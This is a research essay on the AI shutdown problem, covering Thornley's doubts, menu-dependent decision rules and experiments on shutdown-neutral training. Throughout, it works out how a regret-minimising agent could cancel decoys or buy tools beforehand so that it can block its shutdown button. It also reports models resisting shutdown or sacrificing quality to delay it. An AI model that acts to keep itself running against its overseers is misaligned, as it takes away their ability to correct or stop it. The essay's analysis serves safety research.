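Thornley's first doubt was that an agent trained not to block access to its shutdown button might still interfere in other ways, such as setting up a fake button. Developers could train against each trick, but the agent might then learn a list of separate aversions instead of a general one, because there seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulating a button. In 2024, Thornley thought nobody understood AI systems well enough to tell which the agent had learned.

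The median rule appears to avoid this problem because it refers only to press probabilities and needs no definition of manipulation. A threat that lowers the chance of a press from 0.2 to 0.05 counts against an option just as a cut cable does, even if nobody trained the agent on threats. However, an agent can defeat the button without making a press any less likely, for example by building copies of itself that ignore it.

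The rule also prevents behaviour that people want. People are less likely to switch off an agent that works well. If excellent, mediocre and poor work lead to a press with probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, an agent that always chooses the option with the median probability will do mediocre work. Thornley's shutdown-influencing state excludes such cases, because the three actions there affect only the chance of a press. In ordinary work the agent would need to distinguish lowering that chance by doing a good job from lowering it by interfering. That requires a definition of interference, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

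Training could also leave it unclear which rule the agent has learned. An agent that only ever faces Prevent, Leave and Cause will behave the same way whether it has learned to take the middle option, to leave the button alone or to avoid the particular kinds of interference it has seen. Sen's point about consistency has a practical use here. To predict whether the dinner guest would take the last orange, you would need to know why she left the apple, and you can't tell that from her choice alone.

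Thornley's other doubt was that an aversion might be too weak to withstand an unusually good opportunity. The median rule as stated avoids this problem because it never weighs the gains from interfering against anything else. But an agent that gives absolute priority to leaving the button alone avoids it too, so the protection doesn't come from menu dependence. Training also might not produce either rule in its pure form. The agent might instead learn to count taking an extreme option as a loss of 50. It would then choose Leave whenever running was worth 10, but would choose Prevent if running was worth 1,000 and people had a 0.2 chance of pressing the button.

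## Agents that can change the menu before they reach the button

An agent that acts in the wider world helps determine its future options. It may cancel a project, buy equipment or learn a skill long before anyone considers pressing its shutdown button. If its choice at the button depends on the menu, it may have a reason to change the menu first. The figures for the button are again illustrative, calculated from the definitions of the rules.

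### Cancelling a decoy

The minimax regret agent from the earlier example has no view about whether people will press the button. Running is worth 10 to it, shutdown is worth 0, and blocking the button reduces its payoff by 2. The decoy was a risky project worth −10 if people press the button and 20 if they don't. The agent chose Leave when the project was available and Prevent when it wasn't. Now suppose the agent is sophisticated and can first choose whether to keep the project available or cancel it.

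1. If it keeps the project, it will choose Leave, because Leave then has a largest regret of 10 and Prevent has one of 12. It will end up with 0 if people press and 10 if they do not.
2. If it cancels the project, it will choose Prevent, because Prevent then has a largest regret of 2 and Leave has one of 8. It will end up with 8 either way.
3. Comparing these two results, keeping the project has a largest regret of 8 and cancelling it has one of 2.

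The agent therefore cancels the project and later blocks its button. It would do this even if cancelling lowered its payoff by k, as long as k is below 3. Its largest regret would be 8 − k for keeping the project and 2 + k for cancelling it.

More generally, an agent that loses c by blocking the button would sacrifice up to 5 − c to cancel the project first. Its limit over both steps is therefore 5, the same as if there had never been a project, so the decoy does not reduce what the agent will sacrifice to keep running.

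An expected-utility agent has no such interest in the project. If it thinks the button is as likely to be pressed as not, Prevent has an expected utility of 8, while Leave and the project each have 5. It therefore blocks the button whether or not the project is available, and it would give up nothing to cancel a project it was not going to choose.

An agent with foresight also removes decoys that encourage interference. In the case where blocking lost the agent 6, adding the emergency escape made it switch from Leave to Prevent. A sophisticated agent would accept a loss of up to 1 to give up the escape beforehand, and would then leave the button alone. In both cases the agent's earlier choice is between only two results, so it acts as it would if Prevent and Leave had always been its only serious options.

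Thornley calls this foresight Backward Induction. An agent without it might keep the project, but only because it could not see what would follow from cancelling it. Backward Induction therefore gives an agent a reason to care what the menu will be if its choice at the button depends on the menu.

It would be hard to train this interest away by making the agent averse to interfering with the button, because cancelling a project does not affect the button until the agent later blocks the button. The aversion would have to cover giving up a project the agent never intended to carry out, which might look like ordinary tidying to an observer.

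### Which plans belong on the menu

The sophisticated agent measured regret only against results it would actually bring about. Decision theorists have not settled whether that is the right comparison. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) distinguishes the plans an agent can still choose from the plans against which it measures regret. The second set might include forgone opportunities, which are plans that were open at the start but that the agent's own actions have since closed off.

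Their main example is a student whose exam, two days away, may be easy or hard. The numbers here are invented but fit their conditions. Each day of play is worth 4 to her. If the exam is hard, she gains 10 by studying on both days and loses 6 by never studying.

| | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret on day 1 | Day 2, counting only what is still open | Day 2, counting every original plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
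| Study both days | 0 | 10 | 8 | – | – |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

On the first day, a student plans to play and then study. On the second day, if she measures regret only against the plans still open to her, she plays again. If she also counts the plan of studying on both days, which she can no longer carry out, she studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent keeps to its plan whenever it always measures regret against the same plans and learns nothing new. Each plan then has a fixed regret score, so closing off some plans cannot change which of the others has the lowest.

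An agent that counts every plan available at the start therefore still compares its options with the risky project after cancelling it. Leave's largest regret stays at 10 and Prevent's at 12, so the agent gains nothing by cancelling the project and leaves the button alone. A resolute agent that uses minimax regret to choose a whole plan at the outset does the same, because it chooses Leave and keeps to it.

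Halpern and Leung also show why an agent that ignores the past cannot always follow its original plan. They describe two decision problems that become identical after the first move, although the best initial plans require different second moves. The button creates a similar pair of problems. An agent that has cancelled its project faces the same options as one that never had a project, so an agent that looks only forward must treat the two situations alike. But its best plan at the outset was Leave if it had a project to cancel and Prevent if it never had one.

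A sophisticated agent might take an intermediate approach, ignoring forgone plans but counting plans that are still open even though it knows it will not carry them out. Halpern and Leung suggest studying such agents.

| Plans the agent measures regret against | Earlier choice | At the button |
|---|---|---|
| Only plans it will carry out | Cancels the project | Prevent |
| All plans still open | Keeps the project | Leave |
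| All plans open at the start | Keeps the project | Leave |

The agent that counts all plans still open keeps the project because, at the earlier step, the possible 20 gives cancelling a largest regret of 12 and keeping one of 10. But an offer of 3 is enough to make it cancel the project. It then stops counting the possible 20, which is no longer open, and blocks the button. An agent that counts all plans from the start also accepts the offer, but then leaves the button alone, because its largest regret is 8 from Leave and 9 from Prevent.

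Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, offer another way to see the disagreement. They treat dynamic regret as a game in which the agent guesses what its counterfactual selves would have done. An agent that has cancelled the project might imagine a self that kept it and left the button alone, or one that kept it and carried it out. If people do not press the button, the first self gets 10 and the second gets 20, so the agent regrets cancelling the project by 2 or by 12, depending on which self it imagines.

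Looking only forward is easier, because the agent compares the few options still available instead of every plan that was ever open. Many theorists also think that lost opportunities should not affect a rational choice. For the shutdown button, though, the forward-looking agent is the one that cancels the decoy.

### Regret and consistent planning

*Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi 2008) examines how far an agent that looks only forward can avoid such conflicts with itself. In an example from the paper, a safe option is worth 2 in both of two states, a mixed option is worth 4 or 1, and a risky option is worth −1 or 5. With all three on the menu, minimax regret selects the safe option. With only the safe and mixed options, it selects the mixed one. If the agent must first choose between taking the risky option and keeping the other two open,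 it would like to keep the two open and then take the safe one, but it knows that it will take the mixed one instead. A sophisticated agent accepts this and ends up with the mixed option.

Hayashi separates inconsistency caused by new information from inconsistency caused by changing opportunities. An agent can avoid the first and still be prone to the second. For example, an agent might have a single prior and raise its regrets to some power before averaging them. If it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and keeps the power fixed, it stays consistent when news arrives, but it may still change its mind when an option disappears.

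Removing both kinds of inconsistency leaves almost no room for menu dependence. Hayashi proves that, after the first step, a fully consistent agent that looks only forward must still find an option acceptable when other options are removed from the menu. If the agent would pick the safe option from three but not from two, then given the chance to discard the third option first, its later choice will conflict with its earlier one. Among the regret rules that Hayashi considers, only expected utility meets this requirement. If the first step brings no news, the agent must maximise expected utility at that step too.

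A forward-looking agent can therefore be menu-dependent or fully consistent, but generally not both. Halpern and Leung's agent avoids this conflict because it still counts forgone plans when it compares its options. However, their guarantee holds only while the agent learns nothing. In another version of the exam problem, the student learns after the first day whether the exam will be hard or easy. Beforehand she prefers to study on the second day, but once she learns which exam it is, she prefers to play in either case, even though she still counts every original plan. Halpern and Leung give a condition on beliefs that rules this out. Roughly, the agent's set of beliefs must include every combination of its views about what it will learn and its views about what would follow. They note that a well-known condition of this kind often fails in practice.

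News matters even more when the agent reaches the button. Suppose the agent that counts all plans from the start learns that people are about to press. The project would then be worth −10, so the possible 20 no longer matters. Prevent is worth 8 and Leave is worth 0, so the agent blocks the button. A resolute agent that had not foreseen the news might still leave the button alone, but only by ignoring what it has learned. A resolute agent that had foreseen the news would have planned from the start to block the button if it learned that people would press, and to carry out the project otherwise.

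### Axioms for consistency when news arrives

Statisticians face a related problem when they choose a rule before seeing the data. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, take an example from Stoye in which a new treatment succeeds for 99 of 100 people and the standard one for 550 of 1,000. The minimax regret rule for this kind of trial selects the standard treatment. It compares how far each treatment's successes exceed half the people who received it, which is 49 for the new treatment and 50 for the standard one. Few people would follow the rule after seeing those results. (The trial assigns treatments by tossing a fair coin, which would almost never produce such unequal groups, but Lim and Park also find milder conflicts in data from a real experiment.)

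Their solution is for the agent to anticipate how it will judge its options after each observation. The agent needs a single probability distribution μ over the possible observations and, for each observation z, a set Q(z) of beliefs about the state of the world. It then chooses the rule δ with the lowest value of

E_μ [ max over π in Q(z) of E_π (regret of δ(z)) ].

Here δ(z) is what the rule recommends after z, and E denotes an average. The agent finds the worst case separately after each observation, then averages these worst cases using μ. So after making an observation, it will still want to do what it had planned for that observation.

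Lim and Park derive this criterion by adding two axioms to Stoye's axioms for minimax regret. Under the first, irrelevant alternatives do not affect a choice between options whose results depend only on the observation. Under the second, the agent's choice of what to do after one observation does not depend on its plans for the others. With finitely many observations and states, an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it follows the criterion, and its choices uniquely determine μ and the sets Q(z).

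This kind of consistency can make the agent resist shutdown more reliably. Suppose the observation is a message from people, and after an alarming one the agent puts the probability of a press between 0.5 and 0.9. With the risky project available, the highest expected regret is 6 for Prevent, 9 for Leave and 16.2 for the project. So the agent blocks the button whenever it reads such a message, as it had planned.

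The axioms also leave the incentive to cancel decoys in place. Lim and Park's agent is consistent when it receives new information, but this incentive comes from changes in its available actions. Their model takes as given the actions available after each observation, so the agent cannot remove any. Without observations, their criterion reduces to minimax expected regret with one set of beliefs. If that set contains every possible belief and the agent looks only forward, it cancels the project exactly as before.

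### Preferring fewer options

An agent may want to remove options even if they would never change its choice. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, describes a diner choosing a restaurant without knowing which dish she will prefer. There are two equally likely cases: either beef will be worth 4 to her and chicken 1, or beef will be worth 2 and chicken 4. A restaurant that serves only beef is worth 3. At one that serves both, she still orders beef, but half the time she will wish she had ordered chicken, so the larger menu is worth 3 − K, where K measures how strongly she feels regret.

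The value of a menu is the highest expected utility available on it minus K times the lowest expected regret. The same option achieves both, so this agent chooses from any given menu exactly as an expected-utility agent would. Under Sarver's central axiom, dominance, adding an option never makes a menu better if the menu already contains one that is at least as good as the new option when each is the only choice. Adding the option can make the menu worse, because it may turn out better in some state.

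At the button, no decoy can affect what such an agent does, but the agent may accept a loss beforehand to narrow its own choices. Suppose there is no project and the agent loses 2 by blocking the button. If it gives a press a one in two chance, it prefers Prevent, and would accept a loss of up to K to make the block irreversible and so remove the option to Leave. If it gives a press a one in ten chance, it prefers Leave, and would accept a loss of up to 0.8K to get rid of its means of blocking the button. Anticipated regret therefore makes the agent entrench whichever choice it already favours, which is welcome if that choice is Leave but dangerous if it is Prevent.

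The strength of this motive depends on whether the agent also regrets its choice of menu. Someone who picks the beef restaurant might later wish that she had gone to the other one. Sarver extends the model with a strength K₀ for regret about the choice of menu and K₁ for regret about the choice from it. The agent then behaves like the original one with

K = K₁ / (1 + K₀).

If K₁ is 1, for example, raising K₀ from 0 to 4 lowers K from 1 to 0.2. If the agent regrets only its choice of menu, K is 0 and it has no reason to discard anything. An agent that keeps comparing itself with what it gave up gains little or nothing by giving things up, which agrees with Halpern and Leung's result.

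Regret can also make an agent favour inaction. *Choice overload and asymmetric regret* (Buturak and Evren, 2017) combines Sarver's regret with a default option that is exempt from it, so larger menus push the agent towards the default. If developers could make Leave the default, extra options would raise the regret of Prevent but never that of Leave, so no decoy could push the agent from Leave to Prevent. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.3 and K is 0.5. On the original menu Prevent scores 7.3 and Leave scores 7, so the agent blocks the button. Adding a project worth −50 if people press and 20 if they do not cuts Prevent's score to 3.8, so the agent chooses Leave. But if the agent values a menu by the score of the option it would choose from it, it would accept a loss of up to 0.3 to cancel the project beforehand.

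Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, find a similar effect in search. In their model, someone who wants to minimise their largest regret explores as many options as they like, one after another, and then either picks one or takes an outside option. They often become more likely to opt out as the number of options grows, because they fear exploring the wrong ones. If leaving the button alone is the outside option, an agent with many untested ways of disabling it might not try any. This protection could disappear once one method looks easier to investigate, since Auster and Che find that recommendations and differences in search costs can encourage search.

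### Buying a tool

Deciding which plans belong on the menu does not help if the agent can acquire a better way to interfere. Suppose the agent would lose 6 by blocking the button, and so would leave it alone. But it can first get a tool, at a loss of 1, that reduces the loss from blocking to 2. This gives it four plans, since it can get the tool or not and then block the button or leave it alone. Plans that end in Cause are worse than these four.

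| | People will press | People will not press | Largest regret over whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, then Leave | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| No tool, then Prevent | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Tool, then Leave | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| Tool, then Prevent | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The agent buys the tool and blocks the button. A sophisticated agent that looks only forward does the same. It predicts that it will choose Leave without the tool and Prevent with it, with largest regrets of 7 and 3 respectively. It would give up as much as 3 for the tool, so the most it will give up in total is again 5.

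An expected-utility agent also buys the tool if it puts the chance of a press above 0.3, although without the tool it would block the button only if that chance were above 0.6. This is ordinary investment, similar to the early sacrifices that patient agents make in Thornley's Third Theorem. But an expected-utility agent that thinks a press is unlikely does not buy the tool, whereas the minimax regret agent buys it even if people have almost never used the button.

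The agent uses the tool, so the tool is not a decoy, and remembering old options or keeping to a plan cannot remove the incentive to interfere. A resolute agent's best plan at the outset here is to interfere, whereas in the project case it left the button alone because that was its best plan.

### Could designers control the menu?

Developers might try to protect the button by supplying a decoy themselves. For an agent that loses 2 by blocking the button, the decoy would have to be worth more than 16 if people do not press it, and bad enough if they do press it that the agent turns the decoy down. In general, for an agent that loses c by blocking, the decoy would have to be worth more than 20 − 2c, which is about twice the value of running when c is small. If the agent's prospects improved so that running was worth 30, a decoy worth 20 would no longer protect the button, and developers would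 need one worth more than 56. The offer would also have to be real, or at least a bluff that a capable agent could not detect.

The agent must also be unable to cancel the decoy without a large loss. A forward-looking agent will give up as much as 5 − c to cancel it, which is almost half the value of running when c is small. Developers who can impose a loss that large for cancelling a project might do better to impose one for blocking the button. If blocking the button lost the agent more than 5, it would leave the button alone without any decoy.

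They could instead offer the decoy at every step. Suppose that when the agent first has the chance to cancel the project, it can also start the project at once. The possible 20 is then available at that step too. The largest regret is 12 for cancelling the project and 10 for keeping it, so the agent keeps it. This works only if the offer is open from the moment the agent begins to act and never lapses. During any gap, a forward-looking agent that could cancel all future offers would compare leaving the button alone with blocking it, and would cancel the offers.

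The more direct approach is to fix the menu inside the agent's decision rule. Developers could have the agent always measure regret against 8 if people press and 20 if they do not, whatever options it actually has. Leave then has a maximum regret of 10 and Prevent 12 at every step. Nobody has to offer a project, so the agent has nothing to cancel. The agent also has no reason to rewrite the standard, because it would judge the rewrite by the current one, and a rewrite that led it to choose Prevent would have a maximum regret of 12.

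But an agent with a fixed standard is no longer menu-dependent. It gives each option the same score on every menu, so it satisfies Option Set Independence. In effect, it follows maximin after subtracting 8 from every result if people press the button and 20 if they do not. The larger subtraction protects the button because it makes the agent more concerned about losing 2 when people do not press than about being shut down when they do.

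Developers would have to choose these numbers well and revise them as the agent's prospects changed. If running became worth 1,000, an agent with the old standard would block the button. Like the original minimax regret agent, it would also block the button if it could do that first and then carry out the project. If blocking the button lost it nothing, Prevent and Leave would tie at 10, and the agent's tie-breaking rule would decide between them.

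## Whether menu-dependent choice can be trained into AI systems

Thornley guessed that it might be hard to train an agent that keeps violating Option Set Independence. The most relevant experiments were run for other purposes. Researchers have used minimax regret to choose training environments, trained agents to choose at random between lives of different lengths, and tested whether language models change their choices when someone adds an option.

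### Regret as a training objective

An agent can do well in training while learning the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner and keep doing so when the cheese is somewhere else.

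Their remedy uses regret to choose the training mazes. The mouse's regret in a maze is the most any policy could earn there minus what the mouse earns. A second program, the adversary, looks for mazes with high regret, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest where the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains more on those mazes.

Two theorems compare minimax regret training with ordinary training, which maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. A maze is distinguishing if a mouse pursuing the wrong goal there does badly on the right one. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and training stops within some small shortfall ε of the best possible result. Under ordinary training, if distinguishing mazes make up at most a share ε of the mix, a mouse that always heads for the corner can still count as near-optimal. Minimax regret training rules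 this out. Because the mouse can see the whole maze, some policy does as well as possible in every maze, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum falls short by at most ε in each maze, and therefore in any mix of them.

The experiments used three kinds of maze. In one the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and in the third the mouse collected keys to open chests. In the corner and key mazes, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In the dish mazes, 1% was enough to prevent the wrong goal. Every version of regret-based training tested needed only 1% in the corner mazes. The strongest version, which could edit mazes and was given the best possible score in each, learned the right goal even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

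Weaker versions failed when distinguishing mazes were so rare that the adversary seldom came across one. In the mazes with keys, the editing version did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score from the mouse's past results. The mouse rarely scored well by chance where chests were scarce, so the adversary underestimated how far the mouse fell short of that score.

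Only the adversary calculates regret, so this training doesn't make the mouse a regret minimiser. The mouse learns by a standard algorithm that raises its expected reward on whatever mazes it gets. If minimax regret training works perfectly in this setting, the mouse does as well as possible in every maze it sees. It is then a menu-independent agent, because adding a worse route never changes how it ranks two others.

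The result is different if the agent cannot see which state it is in. In the illustrative button decision, suppose running is worth 10, blocking the button loses 2, and the agent does not know whether people will press. An ideal adversary would settle on a press probability of 0.2, at which Prevent and Leave both average 8, and the agent would learn to block the button 80% of the time. If the risky project worth −10 or 20 is added, the adversary would settle on 0.4, at which Prevent and the project both average 8 and Leave averages 6. The agent would then learn to block the button 60% of the time, start the project 40% of the time, and never leave the button alone. The same project moved a minimax regret agent from Prevent to Leave, but that agent could not randomise. Training of this kind allows random choices, which removes that protection.

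The training also wouldn't determine what the agent does on each menu. If one agent trains on both menus, only its largest regret across the two counts. The lowest this can be is 7.2, on the menu with the project. On the other menu, the agent could always block the button, or leave it alone up to 90% of the time, without its regret exceeding 7.2.

An extra option in the training data can also affect what a system learns. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a test of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a language model on people's comparisons between answers. When the invented preference data covered two alternatives, the trained policy almost always gave the one that the majority preferred. When the data also covered a third, the policy almost always gave the other of the original two. Changing which answer a policy learns in this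 way is different from training it to reconsider its answer whenever a new option appears.

### Rewarding agents for varying how long they run

Thornley's own proposal needs an agent that has no preference between lives of different lengths, and researchers have trained small agents towards this. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, have an agent play the same small maze many times in a row, with no memory of earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

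λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

In this formula, k is the number of lengths available, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in this round, and m is the most coins it could collect in a life of that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.9 in the experiments. Suppose there are two lengths, and in the first four rounds the agent chose the short life three times and the long one once. In the fifth round, the exponent is 3 − 2 = 1 for a short life and 1 − 2 = −1 for a long one, so collecting all the coins earns 0.9 in a short life and about 1.11 in a long one. Dividing by m stops the agent from favouring the long life just because it contains more coins.

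An agent with a memory could alternate between the lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one round, an agent without memory does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then collecting as much as it can. They score an agent's neutrality by the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Usefulness, as before, is the share of the available coins it collects at the length it chose.

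In the main example, the agent is shut down after four timesteps, or after eight if it steps on a button that delays shutdown. The best it can do is collect a coin worth 2 before the earlier shutdown or one worth 3 before the later shutdown. After 131,072 rounds, agents had learned to be both useful and neutral, and they had not needed many more rounds than agents with an ordinary reward. But they learned a separate table of actions for each maze, so the experiment could not show whether the pattern carries over to unfamiliar mazes.

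Cullen and colleagues tested this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* by training neural networks on 976 mazes and testing them on 200 others. On the new mazes, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality with two learning algorithms, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The agents scored 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for those with an ordinary reward. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training mazes too closely.

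They also trained four language models. Each prompt describes a task, such as analysing a dataset, and asks the model to choose both when it will be shut down and how good its work will be. The models learned from 2,048 prompts and then faced new kinds of task. A further test measured whether they would sacrifice quality to delay shutdown. In one prompt, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, and its summary of a legal case will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. By writing a script to manage its own running time, the model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the scores fall to 1 and 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline because the work is worse whether shutdown comes early or late. The table compares models trained with an ordinary reward and models trained with the new one.

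| | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward | Sacrifices quality to delay shutdown, ordinary reward | Sacrifices quality to delay shutdown, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94% | 75% |

Usefulness was at least 0.99 throughout. The neutrality scores are estimated from eight answers per prompt. A perfectly random chooser would average only about 0.90 on this estimate, so gpt-oss-20b came close to the maximum. But all four models sacrificed quality to delay shutdown in about two thirds or more of their answers. They learned the pattern they were trained on much better than the neutrality that Thornley derives from it.

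The improvement was larger where delaying shutdown raised the expected score only slightly. On those prompts, the share of answers that delayed shutdown was 17 to 27 percentage points lower than with an ordinary reward. It fell to 45% for Qwen and 48% for Granite. Training that only made the models' choices more random would have moved these shares towards 50% but not below it.

A previous version of the work reported that training roughly halved the average probability of influencing shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. In October 2026, Cullen and colleagues announced that some of their earlier results were partly due to the order in which the prompts listed the options. They reran the experiments with bigger models, random option orders and brief reasoning before each answer.

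These experiments do not show that developers can train an agent to violate Option Set Independence, because Thornley wants agents to have preferences that satisfy it. They also do not test his expectation that it would be easier to train an agent whose choices depend on past offers, because the training was designed to keep the agents from remembering earlier rounds and did not teach them to refuse an option worse than one they had turned down.

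### Adding an option to a language model's menu

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They had the models choose between two investments described by expected return and risk, then added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. Each model received a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that adding the third investment did not change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other.

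The scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with 0.301 for GPT-4o and 0.503 for Claude. By the score's formula, 0.920 means the odds changed by about 17%, and 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15. Even a fifteenfold change may not alter the choice, because a model that favours one investment by 1,000 to 1 will still favour it by more than 60 to 1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable and that the instability shows only when a model is nearly indifferent. They required single-token answers with no prior reasoning, so a model that reasons first might behave differently.

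In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) report how often adding an option changed the choice itself. They made almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option on a list. In most of the tasks, Jev had to work out what a customer wanted from a short message. The researchers first offered the correct label and the most plausible wrong one, then added a third.

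| Added label | Top choice changed, all banking messages | Top choice changed, close calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, random or similar to one of the two | 5–6% | 14–16% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 15% | 31% |

Some of these changes are noise, because Jev often gives slightly different probabilities for identical calls. After correcting for this, Rajput and colleagues still found that every type of added label shifted the odds, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 on the customer messages. The shift grew as they lengthened the list, up to 255 labels.

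How a system reads its options strongly affects how much its choice depends on the rest of the menu. A small model that scores each option separately showed almost no such dependence, while one that reads the whole list in its prompt showed much more than Jev. When the researchers asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the dependence on other labels disappeared, but Jev picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. Some sensitivity to the list may therefore come with useful comparison between options.

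These effects would be hard to use because they don't all run in the same direction. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer drew probability away from the wrong answer, whereas the human shoppers who saw an unattractive second pen shifted towards the better pen it resembled. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a study by Itzhak and colleagues that found this human decoy effect in language models trained to follow instructions. Neither effect looks like minimax regret. A regret minimiser would normally ignore the third investment, yet adding it shifted the odds in all twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models.

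An order effect can also be mistaken for a menu effect, since adding an option may change the positions of the others. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models chose between three products, and listing a product first lowered its chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points. Rajput and colleagues controlled for order by trying every order of the three labels.

Language models also depart from a single ranking when they compare options two at a time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether one ranking plus random error could explain such choices, including choices between moral dilemmas, and rejected that explanation in nearly all cases. This is some evidence that the models are systematically inconsistent across different pairs, but it doesn't show whether their choice between the same two options changes with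 the menu.

None of these tests of added options involved shutdown, and experiments on shutdown have mostly varied the instructions. In the tests by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time after a clarified instruction to comply, but only 2% of the time when that instruction was to take priority over any other. Thorstad adds that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by explaining how to comply, and also by telling them that they were to be replaced with a more capable system. The wording clearly affects resistance, but this leaves open whether adding an unused option would affect it with the wording held fixed.

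### Training menu dependence on purpose

Sensitivity to the menu is common in language models, which gives developers a starting point. But to keep the shutdown button working, the menu's effect would have to favour Leave whatever the other options were, and be strong enough to reverse a clear preference for Prevent. The effects found so far are most visible when a model has only a slight preference, and they depend on the similarity, position and number of the options.

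Ordinary training would probably also work against stronger menu dependence. Suppose the reward for each outcome is fixed, and the agent chooses X over Y on one menu and Y over X on another. Unless X and Y earn the same reward, the agent earns less than it could on one of the menus, and further training will tend to correct that choice. Scoring the agent by its average regret would not help, because average regret ranks options the same way average reward does.

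Developers would instead have to reward the agent for choosing what the menu-dependent rule recommends. Minimax regret recommends Prevent on some menus, so a developer who taught it faithfully would sometimes reward the agent for blocking its shutdown button. A developer who left those menus out, or rewarded Leave on all of them, would be training an aversion to interference, which has the difficulties Thornley raised.

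An agent might still learn a menu-dependent rule in a narrow setting. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to two chosen levels of risk aversion. For a target of 0.0045, its choices on investments it had not seen in training implied a level of 0.00456. That target was a fixed utility function, but a model could also calculate each option's largest regret from a list of payoffs. The fine-tuning did not reliably remove the existing sensitivity to a third option. The model's independence score rose from 0.920 to 0.948 with one target and fell to 0.800 with the other.

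Whether the rule would generalise is much less clear. Cullen and colleagues' models learned to choose at random between shutdown times and carried this over to new tasks, but they usually still sacrificed quality to delay shutdown when the question took a slightly different form. Generalising would be harder for a regret rule, because the prompts in these experiments list every option and its results, whereas an agent in the open world has to work out for itself what it could do and what might happen. Two agents that had learned the same rule could choose differently because one had thought of an extra option.

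Thornley's guess therefore looks reasonable for general and lasting menu dependence, although the evidence is indirect. Researchers could set up a direct test without much difficulty. They could take the prompts in which a model can sacrifice quality to delay its shutdown, train it on a menu-dependent rule, and add options that it does not choose. They would need to randomise the order of the options, use kinds of menu absent from training, and repeat the test after further training the model on ordinary tasks with a fixed reward.
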